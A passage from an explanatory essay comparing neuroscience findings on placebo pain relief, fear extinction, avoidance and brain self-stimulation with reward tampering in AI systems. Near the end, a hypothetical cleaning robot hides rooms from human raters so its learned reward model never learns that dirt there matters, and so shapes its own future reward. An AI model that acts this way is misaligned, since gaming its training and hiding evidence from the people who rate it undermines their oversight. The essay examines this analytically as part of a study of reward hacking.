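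UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists hack brain circuits tied to placebo pain relief* says that training with one type of pain also relieved several others. In an example from Neuroscience News' *The Brain Circuitry of Placebo Pain Relief*, training with heat also helped with inflammation from an injury. *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia* further supports this route, reporting that suppressing the connection from the prefrontal cortex to the PAG inhibited placebo relief in rats with nerve damage.

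Intervention experiments, not just correlations, show that learned cues can reduce nociception in rodents. It is less clear that what a doctor says about a cream has the same effect in a person as repeated doses of morphine have in a mouse.

### Relief at one place on the body

The most detailed evidence about the brainstem in people comes from a University of Sydney study, *Somatotopic organization of brainstem analgesic circuitry* (2025). Researchers applied painful heat to the face, arm and leg of 93 healthy participants (University of Melbourne, *Mapping Brainstem Analgesic Circuits with 7T fMRI*) and used a placebo cream to induce relief. Up to 61% reported less pain where the cream was than at an untreated site (Pain News Network, *Brains Control Pain Differently, Depending Where It's Felt*). In the scans, upper parts of the brainstem were more active during relief in the face, and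 lower parts during relief in the arm or leg.

The expectation that a cream will help one arm seems to reach the part of the brainstem that deals with that arm, since a general lift in mood wouldn't produce a map like this. But the scans show the control circuitry at work, not how much of the arm's signal it removed. The chemistry is also unsettled. The relief mapped onto the lateral PAG, and *Stimulus-independent and stimulus-dependent neural networks underpin placebo analgesia responsiveness in humans* explains that this part relieves pain without opioids, which is hard to reconcile with the naloxone results.

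### How much does the signal change in people?

If a placebo cut the signal in the spinal cord or brainstem, the brain regions that receive it should respond less. Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, using scans of 603 healthy people from 20 studies. They measured effects in standard deviations between people, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Painful stimulation produced peak effects above 0.8, but the effect of a placebo on that response was below 0.2.

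The effect was small but real. Activity fell in the insula, which responds strongly to pain, and tended to fall in a part of the thalamus that receives signals from the spinal cord. People who reported more relief had larger reductions. Zunhammer and colleagues concluded that placebos probably work through a combination of mechanisms that varies with the procedure and the person.

A change in the insula is hard to interpret because emotion and many other things also activate it. Researchers have therefore developed the neurologic pain signature, a weighted pattern of activity across the brain that follows the intensity of a painful stimulus and doesn't respond to several kinds of unpleasant experience without nociception. In an earlier analysis of the same 603 people, placebos lowered the signature response by 0.08 standard deviations and pain ratings by 0.66.

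*Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest single imaging study of placebo pain relief, with 392 people. Participants got the same cream twice, once as an inactive control and once as "Prodicaine", supposedly an effective painkiller. The researchers showed them invented ratings from earlier volunteers, and secretly applied less heat to the Prodicaine patch so that the cream seemed to work. In the scanner, both patches got the same heat. Participants still rated the pain lower on the Prodicaine patch, with an effect size of 0.53. They also rated pressure pain lower, with an effect size of 0.34, although the training hadn't involved pressure. The effect on the signature during heat was only 0.04, and the data were 23 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

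The signature seems sensitive enough to have registered the change, judging by its response to the study's three heat levels, which ranged from 46.5 to 47.5 °C. On a scale from 0 to 1, average ratings rose by 0.062 from the weakest heat to the strongest, while the cream lowered them by 0.054, about as much as cooling the metal by nearly a full degree. The signature rose by 0.245 standardised units over the same temperature range. If the cream had acted like cooler metal on the skin, the signature should have fallen by about 0.21. It fell by 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval extended only to a fall of 0.10.

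The placebo did reduce another brain pattern, by 0.19 during heat and 0.15 during pressure. This pattern predicts how much pain people report beyond what the stimulus and the pain signature explain, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues link it to evaluation. Its specificity to pain is less well established, so the result supports a change in judgement but doesn't show exactly which judgement changed.

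The average result may not hold for every participant. Participants who got more relief with the cream also had larger falls in the pain signature, which may mean that strong responders suppress nociception. But if the skin treated with Prodicaine happened to be less sensitive, both measures would be lower there even if the cream had no effect. Most of the pain in the study was also mild, and stronger pain might engage the descending route more.

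When healthy volunteers receive a placebo cream and are exposed to mild pain, most of the relief seems to arise after the signal has reached the brain. This needn't contradict the rodent results. Wager and Atlas suggest that long conditioning or very strong beliefs may affect pain transmission more deeply than other procedures do, and the rodents' several days of morphine training were strong conditioning.

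### Is it a falsified sensor?

The comparison with tampering depends on whether a placebo changes the pain signal or the judgement of it, because the two changes occur at different points between the world and the reward. For pain, the sensor is the nerve endings and the first relay in the spinal cord. If an expectation weakens the signal there, every later stage receives a reading that would fit a milder injury and cannot recover what was lost, just as software receives a dark picture from a covered camera. That would be a biological counterpart of sensor manipulation, at least in its effect.

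If the expectation changes only the brain's evaluation of pain, the original signal remains available to reflexes and to any learning circuit that receives it directly. The closest artificial counterpart is a robot whose estimate of the dirt changes while its camera image stays the same. Whether this interferes with reward depends on whether the brain learns from the original signal or from the evaluation, and the imaging studies don't settle that. A placebo that changed only what people say about their pain would not change a reward input.

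Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues give a functional reason to expect a placebo to leave the early signal intact. Suppressing predicted sensations early could save energy, but it could also produce false perceptions and shrink the errors from which the brain learns. This idea fits one of their more surprising results, that the placebo increased activity in several regions closely associated with nociception during pressure pain. They suggest that these regions may have been registering a mismatch between the mild pressure participants expected and the stronger pressure they received. If so, the brain still had the information it needed to correct the expectation. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the placebo produced no such increase during heat pain.

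Even a change to the pain signal in the spinal cord wouldn't always falsify it. The descending route from the brain is a product of evolution, and an injured animal running for its life may be better off with less pain.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

A false expectation does less harm if experience soon corrects it. In an experiment described in *Hacking the Predictive Mind*, Jepma and colleagues (2018) studied why this correction can be slow. Volunteers learned to associate abstract shapes with pictures of thermometers showing low or high temperatures, then saw the shapes before receiving painful heat on the forearm or lower leg. The heat was equally strong after every shape, but they felt more pain after the shapes they associated with high temperatures. The pain they felt then influenced how much they expected the next time they saw that shape.

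A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let s be the pain that a stimulus would cause in someone with no expectation, p the pain the person expects, and k the weight of the expectation, between 0 and 1. The felt pain is

x = (1 − k)s + kp

Afterwards the expectation moves towards what the person felt, by the same rule as in Byrnes's enzyme example but with a in place of α:

new p = p + a(x − p)

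Substituting the first equation into the second gives x − p = (1 − k)(s − p), and therefore

s − new p = [1 − a(1 − k)] (s − p)

The error in the expectation, s − p, shrinks by the factor 1 − a(1 − k) with each update. Suppose the stimulus would rate 8 out of 10 (s), the person expects 2 (p), and a is 0.3, so the error starts at 6. If k is 0.5, the person feels 5, which is only 3 more than expected. The expectation then rises by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to 2.9, and the error is still 5.1.

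| Weight of expectation, k | Error at first | After 1 trial | After 5 trials | After 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When k is 1, the person feels exactly what they expected and never learns anything. The enzyme circuit works as if k were 1 between overrides, and each override in effect sets k to 0 for a moment.

When a signal is noisy, combining it with an expectation from past experience usually gives a more accurate estimate than the signal alone, and many theories of pain assume that the brain does something like this. But if the learner then treats the combined estimate as fresh evidence, it counts the old expectation twice. A learning circuit with direct access to s would avoid this, and its error would shrink by 1 − a whatever the value of k. So an intact nociceptive signal could protect learning even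 while a placebo changes what someone feels.

Some kinds of expectation also influence pain more than others. In *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, cues about the strength of the next stimulus changed pain in nearly every participant, but a placebo treatment had no effect on the group as a whole. A result obtained with shapes as cues may therefore exaggerate how well belief in a placebo cream can sustain itself.

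For any k below 1, the equations still bring the expectation to the truth eventually. Jepma and colleagues found a second process that can prevent this. People learned more from outcomes that agreed with a cue's meaning, so pain that was even lower than expected changed their view of a low-pain cue more than pain that was higher. Suppose the signal is equally likely to be 5 or 11, averaging 8, and the person uses a = 0.3 for outcomes below the expectation and 0.1 for outcomes above it. An expectation of 6.5 is then stable on average, because a signal of 11 pushes it up in proportion to 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 and a signal of 5 pushes it down in proportion to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The person keeps expecting too little pain, however many trials there are.

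### What is expected and what is wanted

In a placebo, as in sensor manipulation, the learner's own state changes a reading without changing what is being measured. But the direction of the change differs. In the equation for x, felt pain moves towards p, whatever p is. If the person in the example expects 8 and the stimulus alone would rate only 2, they feel 5, so the expectation increases their pain. An agent that tampers moves the reading towards whatever value gives it more reward. If people could set p purely to reduce their pain, they would always set it to 0.

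In a nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect, a person expects a treatment or stimulus to hurt and it hurts more. *The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain* reports that such expectations raise both pain ratings and activity in regions including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. A system that used expectation to collect reward would have no reason to increase its own pain, but one that used expectation to estimate how dangerous a stimulus is would do so routinely, and would sometimes overestimate or underestimate the danger.

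People have some control over what they expect. In *Pain modulation by self-generated expectations*, Mourkojannis, Wolf and colleagues (2025) asked 42 volunteers to respond to visual cues by making themselves expect less pain, expect more, or leave their expectation alone. Reported pain differed between all three conditions. The volunteers knew what the experimenters wanted, so some of the difference may be in what they reported rather than what they felt. But if any of the difference was in the pain itself, p isn't fixed by evidence alone, and a person could in principle change it to get relief. These volunteers changed their expectations because they were instructed to. An experiment would come closer to showing tampering if it left the choice to the volunteers and found that they learned to expect less pain because it felt better.

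## When fear fades, what has changed?

A rat hears a tone, and then the floor of its cage gives it a mild electric shock. After a few repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, a change that researchers call extinction. It can look as if the rat has learned to turn off an unpleasant inborn signal, but the word "fear" runs together three different things:

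- the shock, which hurts without any learning
- the learned prediction that a shock will follow the tone
- the defensive reaction, such as freezing or running away, which is inborn even when a learned cue sets it off

Yeh, Ozawa and Johansen (2021), in *Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation*, note that innately unpleasant events cause an immediate defensive reaction and activate circuits that form a lasting memory. The shock therefore acts as a teaching signal from which the rat learns to expect a shock after the tone, and this prediction can later set off the defensive reaction by itself. Extinction acts mainly on the prediction, so a rat that no longer freezes at the tone can still freeze, and another shock will still hurt it.

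### A new memory beside the old one

*Dopamine in Fear Extinction* (Salinas-Hernández and Duvarci, 2021) describes extinction as a new learning process that forms its own memories. The old prediction isn't simply deleted, and the best evidence for this is that extinguished fear tends to come back. It often returns after some time has passed (spontaneous recovery), or when the animal meets the cue somewhere other than where extinction happened (renewal). Neither a delay nor a different cage gives the rat new evidence that the tone predicts a shock, so the old prediction must have survived. Fear can also return after another shock (reinstatement), but that is weaker evidence, because the shock is itself new information about danger.

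In a simple model, V is the original prediction, E is the extinction memory, and V − E is the fear the animal shows. If V is 8 and E has grown to 7, the rat shows a fear of 1. If E then loses half its strength in a new place, fear rises to 4.5 without any new shocks.

In mice, different neurons seem to hold the fear memory and the extinction memory. In *Dopamine induces fear extinction by activating the reward-responding amygdala neurons*, Zhang, Flick and colleagues (2025) studied two groups of neurons in the basolateral amygdala that inhibit each other. The group mostly towards the front responds to unpleasant events and holds the fear memory, while the group mostly towards the back responds to rewards and holds the extinction memory. If the amygdala belongs to the learning subsystem, as Byrnes thinks, then in this kind of extinction one learned prediction opposes another.

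### How a missing shock teaches

For the extinction memory to form, the amygdala must receive a signal that a shock hasn't come. Zhang and Flick's team suspected that this signal was dopamine, which often signals that an outcome was better than expected. They gave mice three shocks in a chamber and the next day put them back for 45 minutes without any. A fluorescent sensor measured how much dopamine reached each group of neurons.

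During the first 15 minutes, dopamine at the extinction neurons surged when a mouse stopped freezing and began to move. By the last 15 minutes, when the absence of shocks was no longer surprising, the surge had largely gone. Mice with larger early surges tended to lose more fear, with a rank correlation of 0.88 among eight animals. The fear neurons showed no significant correlation of this kind.

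The team then used light to control the dopamine fibres. Silencing those near the extinction neurons impaired extinction, and the mice froze more in a test the next day. Activating the same fibres made extinction faster. Activating the fibres near the fear neurons did little at first, but late in the session the mice began to freeze more again, without further shocks. *Dopamine Response to Unexpected Aversive Outcomes Drives the Return of Extinguished Fear* (Patel, Tat and colleagues, 2026) also links relapse to dopamine's response to unpleasant surprises. Dopamine's effect on learning therefore seems to depend on where and when it arrives.

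Because these mice had learned to fear a whole chamber, there was no exact moment when a shock failed to arrive, but other experiments did include one. Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning by signaling the omission of expected aversive outcomes*, recorded dopamine neurons that became active when an expected shock didn't come, again only early in extinction. Luo, Uematsu and colleagues (2018), in *A dopaminergic switch for fear to safety transitions*, found that extinction depends on this activity.

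Dopamine's control over extinction is less clear in people. *Dopaminergic drugs modulate fear extinction-related processes in humans, but effects are mild* reports that the drugs make only a modest difference. Unlike mice, people can also learn that the shocks are over by being told. But *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, but not the amygdala* reports that what people had been told affected learning in some regions but not in the amygdala. Someone may sincerely believe that a threat has passed while part of the brain still has to learn this from experience.

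### An expected shock teaches less

An animal learns from a missing shock because it expected one. Expectation also limits how much it learns from a shock that does arrive. When rats learn to fear a tone, their freezing increases over the early trials and then levels off, at a higher level if the shock is stronger. Neurons in the lateral amygdala, where this fear memory forms, respond strongly to the first shocks but less to later ones, once the tone predicts them.

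Johansen and colleagues studied this decline in 2010. In *恐怖記憶の強さを制御するフィードバック機構*, a Japanese summary of experiments published in 2017, Ozawa and Johansen trace it to a feedback route. Once a rat has learned what the tone means, the tone activates the central part of the amygdala. Neurons run from there to the PAG, where they join the route through the medulla to the spinal cord that placebo relief seems to use. The learned prediction can therefore weaken the shock's signal before it reaches the lateral amygdala, where it would strengthen the prediction further.

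A short equation captures the idea:

V ← V + a(s − cV)

Here V is learned fear, s is the strength of the shock, a is the learning rate and c is the strength of the feedback. The prediction cancels cV of the shock's signal, and only the remainder, s − cV, drives learning. Learning stops when the remainder is zero, at V = s/c. If c is 1, this is the standard model of conditioning that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, and fear settles at the strength of the shock.

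If s is 4, c is 1 and a is 0.3, fear rises from 0 to 1.2 after one trial, 2.04 after two and about 3.9 after ten, and settles at 4. The table compares the equation's predictions for a second round of training with what the rats did.

| Second round of training | Teaching signal at first | Fear settles at | Freezing in the rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shock | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 | No change |
| Stronger shock, s = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 | Increased |
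| Same shock, feedback halved to c = 0.5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 8 | Increased when light silenced the route |

To block the feedback, Ozawa's team used light to silence the connection from the central amygdala to the PAG during the tone and shock. Lateral amygdala neurons that had responded weakly to predicted shocks now responded as strongly as they did to unpredicted ones. The rats later froze more than the same weak shock could normally make them. Silencing only the PAG neurons that connect to the medulla also raised fear above its usual limit.

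Two further experiments tied the extra learning to the lateral amygdala. The extra learning disappeared when a drug silenced that region, and artificially activating the region at the moment of the shock produced it even with the feedback intact. But when the team silenced the route during a later test, with the tone but no shock, freezing didn't change. The route affects how much the rat learns from a shock, but the rat doesn't need it to express fear it has already learned.

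This is a clear case of a learner weakening the signal that trains it, and it benefits the rat. Without the feedback, every repetition of a mild shock would add to the fear. Johansen has suggested that a failure of this feedback might help explain post-traumatic stress disorder after repeated trauma, though that remains a hypothesis. In Neuroscience News' *The Power of Expectation Can Restrain Hyper-Emotional Memories in the Brain*, he also says that acting early in the pain pathway is an advantage because many brain areas can then receive the same error signal instead of each calculating its own.

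However, the feedback must have the right strength. In the placebo equations, giving an expectation more weight only slowed the correction of a false belief, as long as k was below 1. Here, c determines the level at which fear settles. If c were 2, the rat would settle at half the appropriate fear and stay there however many shocks it received. The arrangement is safe only while the animal cannot adjust c for its own comfort.

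The direction of the effect is also puzzling. In a nocebo effect, expecting more pain makes a stimulus hurt more, whereas these rats' expectation of a shock weakened the signal that reached the amygdala. Both could be true if the pain that people report is separate from the signal that trains the amygdala. That explanation works less well if the weakening happens in the spinal cord, before the two could separate. Ozawa and Johansen infer from the anatomy that it happens early in the pathway. They also expect other feedback mechanisms, because expectation limits even fear learning that involves no pain.

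The equation describes extinction less well. If s is 0, V shrinks towards 0 and the old prediction should disappear, but spontaneous recovery shows that it doesn't. There is also a physical problem, because feedback that works by suppressing a shock signal has nothing to suppress when no shock comes. This may be why the brain uses a separate dopamine signal to learn from the shock's absence.

### Can learning quiet an inborn fear?

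A tone is frightening only because of what the animal has learned, so extinction can work by opposing one learned prediction with another. Mice, however, instinctively run from a dark disc expanding overhead, using a brainstem circuit that doesn't need the cortex. They can still learn to ignore the disc. The cortex might suppress the reaction each time the disc appears, or it might retrain a circuit below it and then no longer be needed.

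Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, tested these possibilities by switching off brain regions at different stages. They first used a barrier to keep the mice away from their shelter while showing them discs that went from faint to dark. They then removed the barrier and showed the darkest disc six to ten times. Mice trained this way rarely ran.

The experiments focused on a group of higher visual areas in the cortex and on the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small inhibitory region below the cortex that receives signals from both the eye and those areas.

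| Manipulation | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing the higher visual areas | Before training | Mice ran as usual |
| Silencing the higher visual areas | During training | Mice didn't learn, and went on running |
| Silencing the higher visual areas | After training | No effect, and mice still ignored the disc |
| Silencing the vLGN | After training | Mice ran again, but stopped running once the light was off |
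| Activating the vLGN cells that these visual areas excite | Before training | Mice ran less |

The third row counts against the idea that the cortex suppresses the reaction. That group had only eight mice, so the experiment could have missed a small continuing contribution, but silencing the same areas during training had a large effect in just seven mice.

During training, mice relied on the connection from the higher visual areas to the vLGN to learn. Silencing the connection from the higher visual areas to the superior colliculus, which drives the escape, made no difference, and neither did silencing the one from the primary visual cortex to the vLGN. Recordings from the vLGN showed that, as mice learned, most of the cells that the higher visual areas excite came to respond more strongly to the disc, even when the input from those areas was off.

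Chemical experiments suggested how the change lasts. Before training, other neurons inhibit these vLGN cells. During training, endocannabinoids, cannabis-like molecules made by the brain, reduce that inhibition. Blocking endocannabinoid production in the vLGN prevented learning but did not affect how untrained mice escaped. When untrained mice received a drug that activated the endocannabinoid receptor there, they stopped running from the disc, and the effect lasted a long time.

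Silencing the vLGN might make any mouse jumpier, trained or not. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues had already found that suppressing this region makes mice quicker to escape (*Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior by the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus*, 2021). The fourth row of the table is therefore weak evidence by itself for where the memory is. The recordings and the chemical experiments are stronger evidence, as is the finding that destroying the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas impaired learning.

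The vLGN may not account for all of this learning either. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses to a visual looming stimulus* reports that mice can lose this fear and regain it through learning, and that these changes depend on the hippocampus. Mederos and colleagues found that learning was normal when they blocked one type of receptor in the hippocampus, but their training was different, and blocking a receptor is a much milder intervention than silencing a region.

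The cortex thus trains the vLGN, which can then work without it. This fits poorly with a simple version of Byrnes's theory, in which the steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem. The vLGN lies outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, so it presumably belongs to the steering subsystem, yet here the learning subsystem has trained it. Byrnes does allow hardwired circuits to adjust a few numbers, and one of these could be how strongly to inhibit escape when something looms overhead. Whether the vLGN has learned anything more complex depends on how specific the change is, for example whether the mice would still run from a disc in another place.

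The escape circuit remained intact, since mice ran again as soon as the vLGN was silenced. As in the extinction of learned fear, the mice had learned to suppress the old response but had not lost it. Because the experiment measured running, we can't infer whether the disc had become any less unpleasant to the mouse. Suppressing a reaction changes a reward input only if the reaction, or some signal that accompanies it, contributes to reward.

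### Fifteen minutes on a ladder

Byrnes uses a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns to suggest how a human fear might fade. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared. He later enjoyed adjusting the lights near the ceiling.

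In Byrnes's reading, Burns's situation at the top of the ladder hardly changed, so his learned predictors kept predicting fear and the hardwired circuitry acted on those predictions. Eventually an inborn rule forced his heart rate and stress hormones back to normal, because a body can't stay alarmed indefinitely when nothing is happening. The predictors also learned from this override as the correct answer, so they stopped predicting fear in that situation.

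Byrnes acknowledges that this is conjecture. The evidence is one man's recollection, without any measurements. Part of the fear may also have been inborn. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights in male mice* reports that animals without a primary visual cortex still fear heights. A brake like the one in the vLGN might therefore explain Burns's recovery just as well as a retrained predictor would. Ordinary extinction might too, if each moment without a fall counts as an omitted shock.

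The explanations make different predictions about someone who climbs down early. If the fear must last long enough to trigger an override, the person should learn almost nothing from five minutes on the ladder. If people learn from not falling, five minutes should already help a little.

### How avoidance protects a fear

The teacher had put the ladder in the middle of the stage, where Burns had nothing to hold on to. If he had gripped a rail, he could have attributed his safety to it.

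In an experiment reported in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009), volunteers learned that certain stimuli led to electric shocks and that pressing a button could prevent a shock. One of these stimuli then appeared repeatedly without shocks, and only some volunteers had the button available. When the researchers later presented the stimulus with no button, the volunteers who hadn't had the button earlier showed little fear. The others still expected a shock, and their skin still reacted strongly, as if extinction had never taken place.

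Prediction error explains the result. Suppose the stimulus predicts a shock of 8, and pressing the button lowers that prediction by 8. A volunteer who presses expects 0 and gets 0, so there is no error to learn from. Without the button, the volunteer expects 8 and gets 0, and the error of −8 drives extinction. Pressing does not change the shock signal or the learning rule, but it keeps the volunteer from seeing that no shock comes even without the button, which is the one observation that could have corrected the belief.

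The same thing may have happened to the mice. When Mederos and colleagues left the shelter open, mice often kept running from the disc through many repetitions over several sessions. The barrier sped up learning, probably because the mice had to stay and see that nothing happened.

Safety behaviours do not always stop fear from fading. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes the evidence as inconsistent and suggests that it matters whether the behaviour rules out the threat entirely. In both of its experiments, behaviour that did so prevented extinction. Avoidance before extinction training may matter less than avoidance during it, since *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found no lasting harm. That study also mentions evidence that safety behaviours make some patients more willing to attempt exposure therapy.

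Avoidance can also continue after the fear has gone. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) found that people kept taking easy precautions even after extinction. Someone who keeps taking a precaution has little chance to notice if the danger returns in a milder form or the precaution has stopped working.

### When an agent chooses its own evidence

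Artificial agents that learn from the results of their own choices face the same problem. Suppose a cleaning robot once slipped on a wet kitchen floor, and its value function now predicts −5 for cleaning the kitchen and +2 for cleaning the hall. The floor has since dried, and cleaning the kitchen would earn +8. If the robot always picks the option with the higher prediction, it will only ever clean the hall and never collect the reward that would correct the −5. The robot gets stuck this way without interfering with its camera or its reward function. Designers usually deal with the problem by making an agent occasionally try options that look worse, which does for the robot roughly what the barrier did for the mice.

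The question of what has changed matters more when a reward model supplies the reward, because the reward model's judgement is itself learned. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long, rambling answers. Its developers can collect new human ratings and retrain it, and the chatbot will then earn less for rambling. This is a proper correction, like a rat's fear fading when the shocks stop. But suppose people rate only the rooms that the cleaning robot chooses to show them, and those ratings train its reward model. If the robot never shows anyone the space under the sofa, the reward model can't learn from the ratings that dirt there matters. The robot's choices then affect what it will be rewarded for next month, and an agent that can predict this may have a reason to influence the training.

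## Can people and animals raise their own reward at will?

In the cases so far, learners mostly influenced their reward signals as a side effect of expecting relief or avoiding danger. Deliberate tampering would mean acting to raise the signal itself. Rats do this readily if experimenters implant an electrode in certain parts of the brain and let them control the current.

### Pressing a pedal for current

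According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open enclosure where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. An apparatus that let the rat trigger the current soon followed. Olds and Milner published the first report in 1954, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

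Four years later, Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described how strong the effect could be. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When it sent up to half a second of current to a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the best sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

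To test whether the pressing was just a compulsion that took hold in a small box, Olds made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, but only 12 on the fourth. They had received no current yet that day, so they must have been running towards stimulation they remembered. In another test, well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a pedal, and endured more painful foot shocks than hungry rats did for food.

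The leading theory at the time held that reward is always a reduction in some drive, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's rule for hunger. Olds thought his results weakened this theory, because rats were working to add stimulation to their brains. Relief from a drive can still be rewarding, but it doesn't seem to be the only kind of reward. The effect also varied with the electrode's position in the brain. A rat with an electrode in one part of the forebrain pressed the pedal 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

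*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* mentions older studies in which rats chose self-stimulation over food, even to the point of starvation. In its experiment, rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, then gained steadily. The paper presents this as refuting the old idea that the stimulation overrides the need to eat. But these rats received stimulation without having to press anything, so they never had to choose between it and food.

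An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so later experimenters used light to activate only dopamine neurons. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation. Unlike pressing for food, their pressing didn't decline with satiation. Some mice keep pressing even when each stimulation comes with a foot shock, according to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*.

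Addictive drugs act on the same reward system without an electrode. Cocaine, for example, slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, and laboratory animals will press a lever to get cocaine. Both the electrode and the drug act near the end of the chain from world to reward to learning. Neither requires the animal to hold a false belief about the world, since a rat can press a lever for current without believing it has eaten.

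### Does an animal want its own teaching signal?

Dopamine neurons often respond to the difference between what happened and what the animal expected, which is a teaching signal more than a reward. Leaving out discounting, the standard formula is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the prediction error, r is the reward, and the two V terms are the estimated values of the next moment and the present one. Once an animal fully expects a meal, eating it produces no error, so the animal learns nothing more from it. An electrode could add its pulse after the subtraction, where expectation can't cancel it. Suppose each press always counts as an error of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of pressing then rises by 1 each time without limit, whereas if pressing delivered food with a reward of 10, its value would approach 10 but never exceed it. This would explain why self-stimulation is so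 compelling.

But the explanation also implies that animals should work for a pulse of natural strength. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, tested this in rats. Natural error signals typically reach 10 to 20 impulses a second, while self-stimulation experiments often use 50 or more. Six rats could press a lever for one-second bursts at 20 per second, and five could do so for bursts at 50 per second. Both groups could earn sugar pellets on another lever.

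When one press was enough, the rats pressed for either kind of burst. The researchers then raised the requirement to an average of five presses and later ten. Rats in the 50 group pressed about as hard for dopamine as for sugar. Those in the 20 group kept pressing for sugar but not for dopamine.

In a separate experiment, nine rats had already learned that a light meant food. Rats normally learn little about a sound added to such a light, because the light already predicts the food. When the researchers delivered the weaker, 20-per-second burst along with the food, the rats did learn to expect food after the sound. A dopamine signal close to its natural strength can therefore change what an animal learns without becoming something it will work hard to get. Quieting the AgRP cells had the same limited effect in mice.

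Millard and colleagues suggest that the stronger stimulation produces an unnatural sensory event, which the rat treats as a particular reward, like a food. If so, the experiments on self-stimulating rats show that animals can come to want an artificial signal, but they are weak evidence about whether animals want the everyday signals that train them.

*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* seems to suggest the opposite. Its simulated agent picks each small movement to get as much dopamine as possible, and it reproduces the behaviour of mice exploring without external reward. But this result fits equally well whether mice seek dopamine or simply repeat whatever dopamine has strengthened, because any successful learner will look as if it's maximising the signal that trains it.

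### Raising dopamine from within

Outside a laboratory, an animal has no wire in its brain, so it would have to raise the signal by its own mental activity. *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* (Foo, Lozada and colleagues, 2021) found that mice can learn to do something like this. Dopamine in a sensory region of the mouse cortex rises spontaneously about once every two minutes. The researchers implanted cells there whose fluorescence changes with dopamine, and used them to check the dopamine level four times a second. Whenever it passed a threshold, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. The researchers raised the threshold as the mouse succeeded and lowered it when it didn't.

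Nine mice trained for an hour a day. Their average level stayed flat on the first day but rose significantly on the second, when the spontaneous rises also became larger and more frequent. The next day the mice got no sugar, and the level stopped rising. Three of them then had another day with sugar, when the level rose again, and another without, when it did not. Three different mice got sugar at random times and showed no increase, so sugar alone doesn't seem to explain the result, though three is a small control group.

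In untrained mice, dopamine rose about 11 seconds after licking began, but by the second day of training it rose 5 seconds before licking. Foo and colleagues take this as a sign that the mice were producing the dopamine to get the reward. But the set-up may explain part of the shift, because no sugar arrived until dopamine had risen. The mice were also working for sugar. If extra dopamine in this region were rewarding by itself, they would have had a reason to keep producing it after the sugar stopped.

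In people, the comparable experiments use neurofeedback, which shows volunteers their own brain activity as it happens. MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, targeted the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small midbrain region that is a major source of dopamine. *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area using real-time fMRI* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Nineteen people lay in a scanner and tried to motivate themselves for 20 seconds at a time while a picture of a thermometer showed their VTA activity. They did this 15 times, for a total of five minutes of practice. Before and after the training, the researchers compared self-motivation with counting backwards in fours, without showing the thermometer.

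Before training, people's efforts to motivate themselves didn't consistently activate the ventral tegmental area (VTA), but afterwards they did, even without the thermometer display of VTA activity. Volunteers who got no feedback or false feedback didn't learn to do this, and those who got feedback from the nucleus accumbens, another reward region, didn't learn to control it. According to Duke University's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016), some people imagined encouragement from parents or coaches, and others imagined their efforts being rewarded. The team hadn't tested whether the training changed behaviour. The study also can't show how many days the skill would last, because it had only one training session, and the scanner measures blood oxygen, which is only an indirect sign of dopamine release.

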